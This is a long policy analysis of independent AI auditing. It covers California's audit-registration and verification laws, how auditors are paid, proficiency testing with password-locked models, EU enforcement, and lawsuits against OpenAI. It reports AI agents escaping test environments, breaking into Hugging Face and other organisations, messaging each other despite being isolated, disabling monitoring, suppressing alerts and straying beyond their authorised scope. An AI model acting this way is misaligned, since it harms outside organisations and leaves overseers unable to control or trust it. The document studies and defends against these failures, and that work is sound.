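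Zvi's main complaint is that no assessor is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That is the central question of the audits that Illinois will require. I would not rate the whole programme AAL-2 until somebody checks this, even though Apollo's part comes close.

OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second project of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

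## Who may audit, and who pays

OpenAI chose the four groups that are assessing it, and the law left that choice entirely to the company. Until 2029, nobody will need a licence to sell an AI audit in California. The state has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the Governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

Older industries check their auditors in four ways:

- Registration puts the auditor on an official list, so that clients know who is doing the work and where to complain. It is rarely proof of skill.
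- Designation means that a public authority picks organisations for a particular job, as EU member states do with the notified bodies that examine gas boilers.
- Accreditation tests competence, usually against ISO/IEC 17025 in the case of laboratories.
- A code of conduct sets out what members of a profession promise to do. It works best when somebody can expel them.

California has now legislated for the first two.

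### California's register

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

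A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Someone who checked whether the fictional developer had followed its own safety framework, as SB 53 requires, would have to register. A group that only reran the 100 network-intrusion tasks and reported a score probably wouldn't, because it would be measuring the model and not the company's controls. Much of METR's and SecureBio's work therefore seems to fall outside the law's scope.

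To register, an auditor submits its contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of its services and a written procedure that refers to recognised standards, as a law firm's guide on Mondaq explains. The auditor doesn't have to pass an exam. It does have to follow rules on independence:

- It can't take on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
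- It can't evaluate its own earlier work.
- It can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer in the previous 12 months.
- Its staff can't seek or accept a job with the developer while they are working on the audit.

An earlier draft of the rule barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final version would let them join the developer immediately. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, writes that the few people with both technical and governance skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. An auditor who hopes for such an offer has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions a job until the report is finished.

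The report goes to the developer. It must cover the audit's scope, results, supporting documentation and limitations, the fixes needed for any deficiencies, and whether the developer followed its internal safety standards. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit complied with the law. An auditor of the fictional developer could note in the limitations section that a real intruder would make more than one attempt per task.

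Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. But the transcripts of the intrusion test may belong to an evaluator who never had to register, and AB 1405 wouldn't stop that evaluator from deleting them. A careful auditor would copy the transcripts it relied on into its own file.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the reporting and independence requirements because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them. This should bring more firms into the market, but an accountant's licence is not evidence that its holder can tell whether a poor result is due to the model or the test. The agency estimated that a 2025 draft of the bill would cost it $5–10 million a year,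 according to a Senate analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 1405*.

### Independent verification organisations

SB 813, signed on the same day, adds a voluntary tier above registration. The agency can designate auditors as IVOs if they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to submit their benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider their technical staff, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether they are free from control by the companies they assess. It can suspend or terminate a designation for reasons that include poor documentation, misrepresentation and cybersecurity lapses.

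An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Every year it reports to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't have to include its findings about any company. If it redacts trade secrets or security details, it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

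The law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, but it gives them an incentive. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose an intruder used the fictional developer's model to break into a hospital, and the hospital sued. The developer could show the court its audit, and the hospital could argue that the audit had missed something. The law firm on Mondaq thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor but finds the exact meaning unclear. An audit could also hurt the developer if it had listed a deficiency that the company never fixed, because the hospital would want to show it to the court.

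The earliest drafts offered developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that they gave certified companies a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the hospital would have had to prove carelessness despite the certificate. Dropping that presumption was sensible while nobody knew how good the certifiers would be, but it also gives developers less reason to volunteer for certification.

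Virginia may have adopted a framework of this kind before California, although Newsom's office calls California's the first in the country. *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (FastDemocracy, 2026) records that Virginia's governor approved a bill on IVOs in April 2026, effective 1 July. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would license IVOs. If each state issues its own credential, a small auditor will have to maintain several, although SB 813 requires the agency to align its procedures with existing audit standards where practicable.

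### The executive order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to bring them into effect sooner. SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, and the order moved the deadline to 1 May 2027.

AB 1405 required the register by 1 January 2029, and accounts of the order disagree about the new deadline. The guide on Mondaq gives both 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 May as the deadline for the IVO criteria and 1 December as the deadline for the register. The December date is more likely, since the guide seems to have taken the May date from the IVO deadline. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029, because the legislature set that date and a governor's order can't change it.

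The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on four ideas, which TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists:

- requiring frontier companies to have an IVO on site for regular audits and evaluations
- having their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified to a standard that an IVO considers adequate
- creating a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would check on an ongoing basis
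- counting loss of control, as in the Hugging Face attack, among the critical safety incidents that companies must report

Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. The advisers included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. In 2019, she and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed that governments license private regulators for AI. The IVO closely resembles that idea.

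The experts went further than the order had asked. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they want the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Under their proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build its own successors. California could then decide, for the fictional developer, whether 20% was an acceptable limit and how many attempts the model should get.

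The legislature would have to pass these proposals. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so they also need his successor's support. If they became law as written, IVOs would go from an optional service to a bottleneck for every frontier model.

### What evaluators ask of developers

California's rules protect the public from bad auditors, while AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, mainly protects evaluators from uncooperative developers. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, an evaluator under AEF-1 needs at least open-ended query access to the model and ideally access to its internals. The evaluator also needs enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the scope, methods and how it presents the findings.

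| | AB 1405 | SB 813 | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Anyone selling a covered audit | Auditors who apply for designation | Evaluators who choose to use it |
| Main demand | Independence, a full report, ten-year records | Expertise and sound methods | Adequate access, time, resources and autonomy |
| Who enforces it | State agency, Attorney General | State agency | Nobody, though readers can see a shortfall |
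| A four-day test with no access to internals | Allowed, if the report describes the limits | Depends on criteria still to come | Falls short of its recommended 20 business days |

SecureBio's disclosure about the Astra model didn't get it more time, but such disclosures let customers and regulators see which developers repeatedly give their testers too little. California's agency could adopt these conditions when it writes the IVO criteria. An IVO would then have to turn down an assignment that gave it too little time, so a developer couldn't get a state-approved assessment by rushing the IVO.

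### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

SB 813 is based on the assumption that an auditor can take a company's money and stay honest if the fee doesn't depend on the result. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment that tested something close to that assumption in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

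Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited, measured emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Separate technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, usually within a few weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

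Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in the smoke), but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully for the plants where the pool paid them, so the difference wasn't due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

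Plants in the new group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the old group. This modest drop came mostly from the worst polluters, and it depended on a regulator that read the reports and could punish plants.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI. It tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements. Chimney emissions are also easier to recheck than a model's performance. Two technicians who measure the same stack on similar days should get similar readings, but two good evaluators can get scores of 14 and 31 from the same model if they allow different numbers of attempts.

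Still, the result suggests that SB 813's rule on fees is not enough. The Gujarat auditors had a reason to pass a plant even without a contract that tied their pay to a pass, because they knew the plant would choose its auditor again the next year. A developer can likewise pay an IVO the market rate, with no conditions, and hire a different one after an unwelcome report.

### Pooled funds, levies and lotteries

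*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) supports its case for an AI Assessment Fund with an earlier example of industry setting up joint inspection. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the German inspection companies that still test cars, lifts and boilers.

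Each large company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. That is an estimated $10–50 million per company, similar to the average audit fee for an S&P 500 company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

The proposal would remove the two features that caused the problems in Gujarat, where plants chose their auditors and paid them directly. But capital spending is a poor base for the charge, because a company that rents its computing power from a cloud provider may own few data centres and would pay little. Total spending on training and research would be fairer. The fund is also voluntary, so a company could leave after a bad report, and the others would then have to cover its share or accept fewer assessments.

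A compulsory levy would fix the second problem, and American accounting has a partial example. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and is funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers. These inspections are in effect Gujarat's repeat measurements, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors instead of having them assigned at random.

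| Model | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who rechecks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Gujarat system | The plant | The plant | Nobody, as a routine |
| New Gujarat system | A lottery | A central pool, at a flat fee | Separate staff, on a random sample |
| SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, at market rates | Nobody, as a routine |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Officials can order an extra assessment |
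| AI Assessment Fund | The fund | AI companies, by capital spending | A second reviewer |
| Donations, as at METR | Evaluator and developer agree | Donors | Nobody, as a routine |

Donor funding frees evaluators from needing developers' fees, but developers still choose who tests their models. METR can't test a model unless the developer gives it access, so even an evaluator that takes no fees has a reason to stay on good terms. METR and Redwood admitted to a similar pressure after the Hugging Face investigation. A legally binding lottery to assign evaluators would remove that pressure, because developers couldn't refuse the evaluator they drew.

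A regulator could choose auditors by lottery from the candidates qualified for each type of risk. A single lottery for all risks wouldn't suit AI, since an expert in pathogens can't assess a network-intrusion test. If three groups were competent to run the fictional developer's intrusion test, the developer could object to one for a stated conflict of interest, and the regulator would draw between the other two. Protecting trade secrets would be harder, because the developer would be opening its systems to a group it hadn't picked, and that group might have worked for a rival the year before. Strict confidentiality rules with penalties would help, as they do for tax inspectors.

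Rechecking is the cheapest part of Gujarat's system to copy. Suppose the intrusion model solved 22 tasks, but the first evaluator wrongly marked eight of them as failures and reported 14. A second team that re-marked 20 randomly chosen transcripts would have about an 84% chance of finding at least one of the eight errors. Re-marking wouldn't reveal that the first team had supplied poor tools. To find that out, the second team would have to rerun some of the tasks in its own way.

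### Too few people

In 2024 METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff, announced $17 million from the Audacious Project, a programme that brings donors together, as its share of a $38 million award with the research organisation RAND. AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier auditing but doesn't plan to conduct audits itself, started with $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff over two years. Kahn lists Fathom among AVERI's funders, and ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names it as the sponsor of SB 813. A few organisations are therefore paying for the theory of AI auditing and lobbying for the laws, which narrows the range of ideas, though it isn't improper.

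A rough estimate gives the size of the shortage. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months, to examine one type of risk, secret disloyalty. If the FRONTIER Act had covered five companies, and each had needed an assessment of that depth for the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, one round would have taken 480 person-months, or 40 people working for a year. The bill called for reports at least every six months, so the total might have been 80 people. Repeat assessments would go faster, and some risks need less work than secret disloyalty, but even half that number would occupy nearly everyone at METR full time.

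AVERI's budget works out at about $460,000 per person per year, so 80 people would cost around $37 million, plus computing power. One large company's contribution to the proposed fund could cover that. Finding 80 people who can do the work and will turn down higher salaries from developers is much harder than paying them.

In Kahn's article, Miles Brundage proposes mixing staff from audit firms, penetration-testing companies (which break into clients' networks with permission), AI safety nonprofits and universities. Big commercial firms could supply people quickly, but they bring existing conflicts of interest. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to Accenture, which in December 2025 announced a joint business group with Anthropic and a plan to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. California's agency will have to decide, for many large firms, whether a relationship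 like this would "reasonably be expected" to impair the evaluator's judgement. If it always decides yes, few firms with enough staff will qualify, and if it always decides no, the rule will have little effect.

### When everyone waits for the same auditor

A law that requires an audit before release gives a few licensed bodies a lot of power over when models are released. Suppose there are two bodies, each can handle one assessment at a time, and an assessment takes eight weeks. If five developers apply in the same month, the fifth gets its result after 24 weeks. The developers will reasonably complain that the queue is delaying useful products.

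The EU has already run short of auditors for medical devices. A 2017 regulation required manufacturers to get new certificates, but there were too few notified bodies to issue them in time. In 2023 lawmakers moved the deadline for many older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028. This kept the devices available to patients, but it also let them stay on the market for several more years without the stricter checks the law required.

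Illinois avoids most of this because its audits are annual and don't hold up a release. The FRONTIER Act would also have let companies wait until a licensed IVO had room for them. California's November proposal is more exposed because it calls for testing at every stage. Regulators who want checks before release should license auditors well before the requirement takes effect and let an auditor review a company's testing methods in advance, so that only the new model's results are left to check at the end.

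### Who is missing

The people who do this work are also concentrated in a few rich countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that African teams often supplied data, language skills and test design while outside institutions controlled the computing power and the framework. Teams that designed a test but didn't control the resources to run it were at most partially independent. The study cites a United Nations estimate that 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power.

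The study found a similar division of labour in the international network of government AI institutes. In three joint testing exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from labelling data in the first exercises to designing tasks on fraud and phishing, but the published records don't show it running a model. Kenya may still have been able to run one, and the 12 well-documented projects are not a full survey of Africa.

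The gap in access affects results as well as fairness. A model that refuses to write a phishing message in English may write a convincing one in Kiswahili, and an evaluator without Kiswahili speakers wouldn't notice. Giving free queries to more people won't close the gap if the provider can withdraw that access after a critical report. A pooled fund could pay for computing power that no developer controls and reserve part of it for evaluators outside the usual countries.

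### Testing the testers

An independent, well-paid auditor may still lack the skills to do the job. AB 1405 requires auditors to report certifications only if they have any. SB 813 requires enough technical expertise, and the agency has until May to define that. Accreditation can't ensure competence while AI has so few recognised test methods.

Laboratories in other fields take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories, compares their answers with the known value and tells each one how far off it was. Password-locked models could serve as the sample for AI evaluators. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Evaluators without the password would have to bring out the hidden ability some other way, and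 the organiser would know how much was there. In the paper, fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to bring it out.

California could give each IVO applicant a password-locked model that can solve 31 of 100 tasks when unlocked. An applicant who reported 14 would have shown that its elicitation was too weak to rely on. Passing would be a minimum requirement and not a guarantee, because a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that has learned to hold back for its own reasons. The agency would still learn more from this test than from a list of certificates.

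### Tests that reached real systems

Competence also includes not harming anyone during the test. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Random Lengths News refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

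The break-in at Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August incident report, the company found only on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, that agents in an evaluation it was running had probably done it. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the evaluation.

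These incidents point to a set of controls that any evaluator of dangerous abilities should have:

- Before the run, someone who didn't build the test environment tries to reach the internet from inside it, and signs a record that they failed.
- The network blocks every system that isn't on a written list of permitted targets. An instruction telling the model to stay within the list is not enough.
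- The test machines hold no working passwords or keys for real services.
- Agents that are meant to work separately have no shared storage or channel, and someone checks this during the run as well as before it.
- An alarm stops the run automatically if the machines contact anything unexpected, and a named person with the authority to stop it is on duty throughout.
- The logs go to a separate system that the model can't change, and staff review outgoing connections after every run.
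- A written plan says who will warn an affected organisation, and how soon.

The contract should also state whether the developer or the evaluator is responsible for each control. Otherwise each may assume that the other has checked the network.

These controls cost money, and evaluators with the deepest access need them most. Testing the fictional developer's model with its safeguards off gives the evaluator the version most useful to an intruder. A nonprofit with ten staff would then need security close to the developer's own. Such tests could run inside the developer's secure environment, but the developer would then control the machines and the logs. A government or a pooled fund could instead build a shared test facility that small evaluators book by the week.

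Evaluators can also lose access because of poor controls. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations as part of its response to the incidents. That was a reasonable precaution, but it stopped outsiders from testing for the ability that had caused the damage. A developer could use a similar pause to avoid scrutiny, so a regulator should require any pause to have an end date and let an approved facility run the tests in the meantime.

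## What follows from a finding

Suppose an outside auditor gives the fictional developer's model ten attempts at each network-intrusion task instead of one, and the model solves 31 of 100 tasks, above the developer's own 20% threshold for adding safeguards. Whether the model gets those safeguards then depends on who receives the auditor's report and what they have the power to do.

| What may follow | Who decides | On what authority | By early December 2026 |
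|---|---|---|---|
| A delayed or withdrawn release | The developer, or the European Commission | The developer's framework or its discretion; Article 93 of the AI Act | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; no order from the Commission |
| Required fixes | The Commission, or a judge | Article 93; an injunction | California has asked a judge for one |
| Publication | Evaluator and developer, or lawmakers | Their contract; disclosure laws such as SB 53 | Common, often with redactions |
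| A fine | The Commission, or a judge | Article 101 of the AI Act; state law | None under the AI Act |
| A court case | An attorney general, or private plaintiffs | State law | Two California complaints in November |
| Dearer insurance | The insurer | The insurance contract | Very little public evidence |
| Nothing | Whoever receives the report | No duty to act | Always possible if only the developer sees the report |

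The second column lists auditors and evaluators only once, for the decision to publish, and they often share that decision with the company they checked. Under the White House Accord, a committee of the company's own board reads the findings.

### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

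Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer for neglecting its duty to evaluate, giving the Commission incomplete or misleading information, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a measure that the Commission has requested. The fictional developer could therefore be fined for withholding its transcripts even if nobody proved that its model was dangerous. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

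Under Article 93 the Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before it can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk, it must have evaluated the model under Article 92, its own testing power, and the evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern. The outside auditor's result of 31 would not be enough, so officials would have to test the model again or appoint experts to do it. Oddly, the clause on withdrawing a model mentions no evaluation, although withdrawal is the harsher step.

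So far the Commission has only requested information, and it sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

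On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still didn't know how many there had been or how many had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

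People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to these cases. The Act does not cover research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on experimental models. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a court rejected that argument, the EU could not punish a company for losing control of a model in a test, though it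 could punish one for selling an unsafe model.

Virkkunen also told reporters that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 does not require outside testing. That requirement is in the voluntary Code of Practice, so the Commission would find it harder to enforce against a developer that never signed.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. ITPro gives the same reason. No regulator had ordered this, so internal tests can evidently lead a company to hold back its newest model even when it is racing several rivals and gives up a lot by doing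 so.

To confirm that OpenAI had followed a rule, an auditor would need to know how often the model strayed, what rate the company had decided beforehand was too high, and who could have overruled the result. If the company had set no such rate, a later model could stray just as often and still go on sale.

Cancelling a release also does little by itself to reduce the risk that came to light in July, because the experimental models that broke into Hugging Face were not on sale. The remedy is better control of the tests. OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

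### Limits that a developer can move

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the extra safeguards its own safety framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report (Fortune, 2026).

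OpenAI wrote the rule, explained what it meant in the document that accompanied the model, and decided that the model lacked the necessary autonomy. For that decision it relied on its own experts and on proxy tests, which measure something related to the ability in question. OpenAI may have been right about the model, but an auditor would have had to choose between two readings of the framework with no neutral way to do so. Courts usually read ambiguous wording in an insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. An audit law could apply the same principle to safety frameworks, which would give developers a good reason to write clearly.

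Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this unconditional promise. Under that version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

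There is a reasonable case for this change. If one careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the less careful companies end up with the most capable models. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure also gives the public false comfort. But the change can reverse an audit's finding. If Anthropic had gone on training a model without adequate safeguards while a rival was level with it, an auditor with the same evidence would have had to report a breach in January and compliance in March. The new condition is also harder to check, because the size of Anthropic's lead depends partly on rivals' unreleased models, which its auditor can't inspect.

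The fictional developer could likewise raise its limit from 20% to 35% after receiving the auditor's report. Illinois would require it to publish and justify the change within 30 days. The disclosure would be embarrassing, but it wouldn't add any safeguards to the model.

An audit against the developer's own limit is still useful because it can catch a company that breaks its rules without disclosing it. It would be much more useful if a looser limit applied only to models whose testing began after the company announced it. The 31 would then still be judged against the old 20% limit. Any loosening could also require approval from a regulator or an independent verification organisation, while stricter limits took effect at once.

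### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office had served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

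The suit claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a whole community shares. On the nuisance claim, the state argues that testing without proper safeguards could hurt outsiders more than it benefits society (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

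Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. In California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state sets the company's assurances of strict control and constant oversight against what happened during its evaluations:

- In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's systems.
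- By its own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- It failed to follow its own internal policies.
- It admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents.

The state also uses OpenAI's published research. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, and a month later it found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

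No court has ruled on these allegations. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 are cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since July. The point about publishing is fair, because a company that had published less would have given the state less to quote. But the gap between 27 and more than 80 is also part of the case, so disclosing less carries a legal risk too.

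The state requests a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each defendant committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. A judge could count many more violations, for example by treating every misleading statement as a separate one. The court orders the state wants would matter more. They would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and remedy the nuisance.

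The two claims rest on general laws that are much older than SB 53. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, which can include a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can win by proving that OpenAI gave the public a misleading assurance, even if it can't prove that OpenAI broke its framework. This partly addresses the problem of movable limits, because rewriting the framework doesn't undo what OpenAI has already told its customers about its tests.

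The state has also had trouble getting records. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. The European Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete answer, but an American attorney general generally has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

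California has a financial reason to be lenient with the AI industry. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. Half was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta sued anyway, but a future attorney general might hesitate to do so.

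Private groups can also sue. Four nonprofits drew up a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law, dated four days before the state's suit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' warnings that their technology could cause a catastrophe. As private plaintiffs, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which the Attorney General does not have to do.

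### Whether testing can change conduct

Miranda Bogen said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", citing the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)). She founded and directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, and used to lead responsible-AI strategy at Meta.

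A CDT paper that she co-wrote the same month warns of capture, in which the checkers come to serve the industry, and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies because small ones can't afford to comply. It also warns that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

Bogen's earlier work illustrates her point. At Upturn, a research group, she co-authored a study showing that Facebook's system for delivering adverts could produce biased outcomes. In 2022 the company, by then called Meta, settled a housing-discrimination case with the US Justice Department. It agreed to build a new system to reduce differences in who saw housing adverts, and to let an outside reviewer check it. The penalty was only about $115,000, the legal maximum, so the enforceable agreement mattered far more than the money. The Justice Department had the power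 to demand a repair to the problem the study had found, but its case would probably have been weaker if researchers had never measured the bias.

The pollution experiment in Gujarat supports Bogen too, since the plants that cleaned up had reason to fear a regulator. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo, METR and Transluce give those groups some freedom to publish, but none of them can order OpenAI to fix what they find.

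### Reputation, customers and insurers

People who put more faith in publication argue that a bad finding costs a company money even if officials take no action, because its reputation suffers, customers leave and insurers charge more.

There is some evidence that concern for reputation may lead companies to act on findings. After the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI published reports, tightened its test environments and brought in four outside groups. But California had opened an investigation by September, the Commission was asking questions, and OpenAI said the outside assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, as ITPro reports. It is impossible to tell how much of the response was due to embarrassment and how much to the threat of legal action.

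The argument that customers will react to a finding is weaker, because the people harmed are often not customers. OpenAI said the July incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked (Xinhua). A business that used ChatGPT therefore had little selfish reason to leave, even though Hugging Face had been broken into. Customers would have a stronger reason to react to a finding that affects them directly, such as that a model leaks their files.

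Investors may become a more useful audience for audit findings. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, which requires it to disclose its material risks. Investors can sue a company that misleads them, so hiding a serious audit finding could be expensive.

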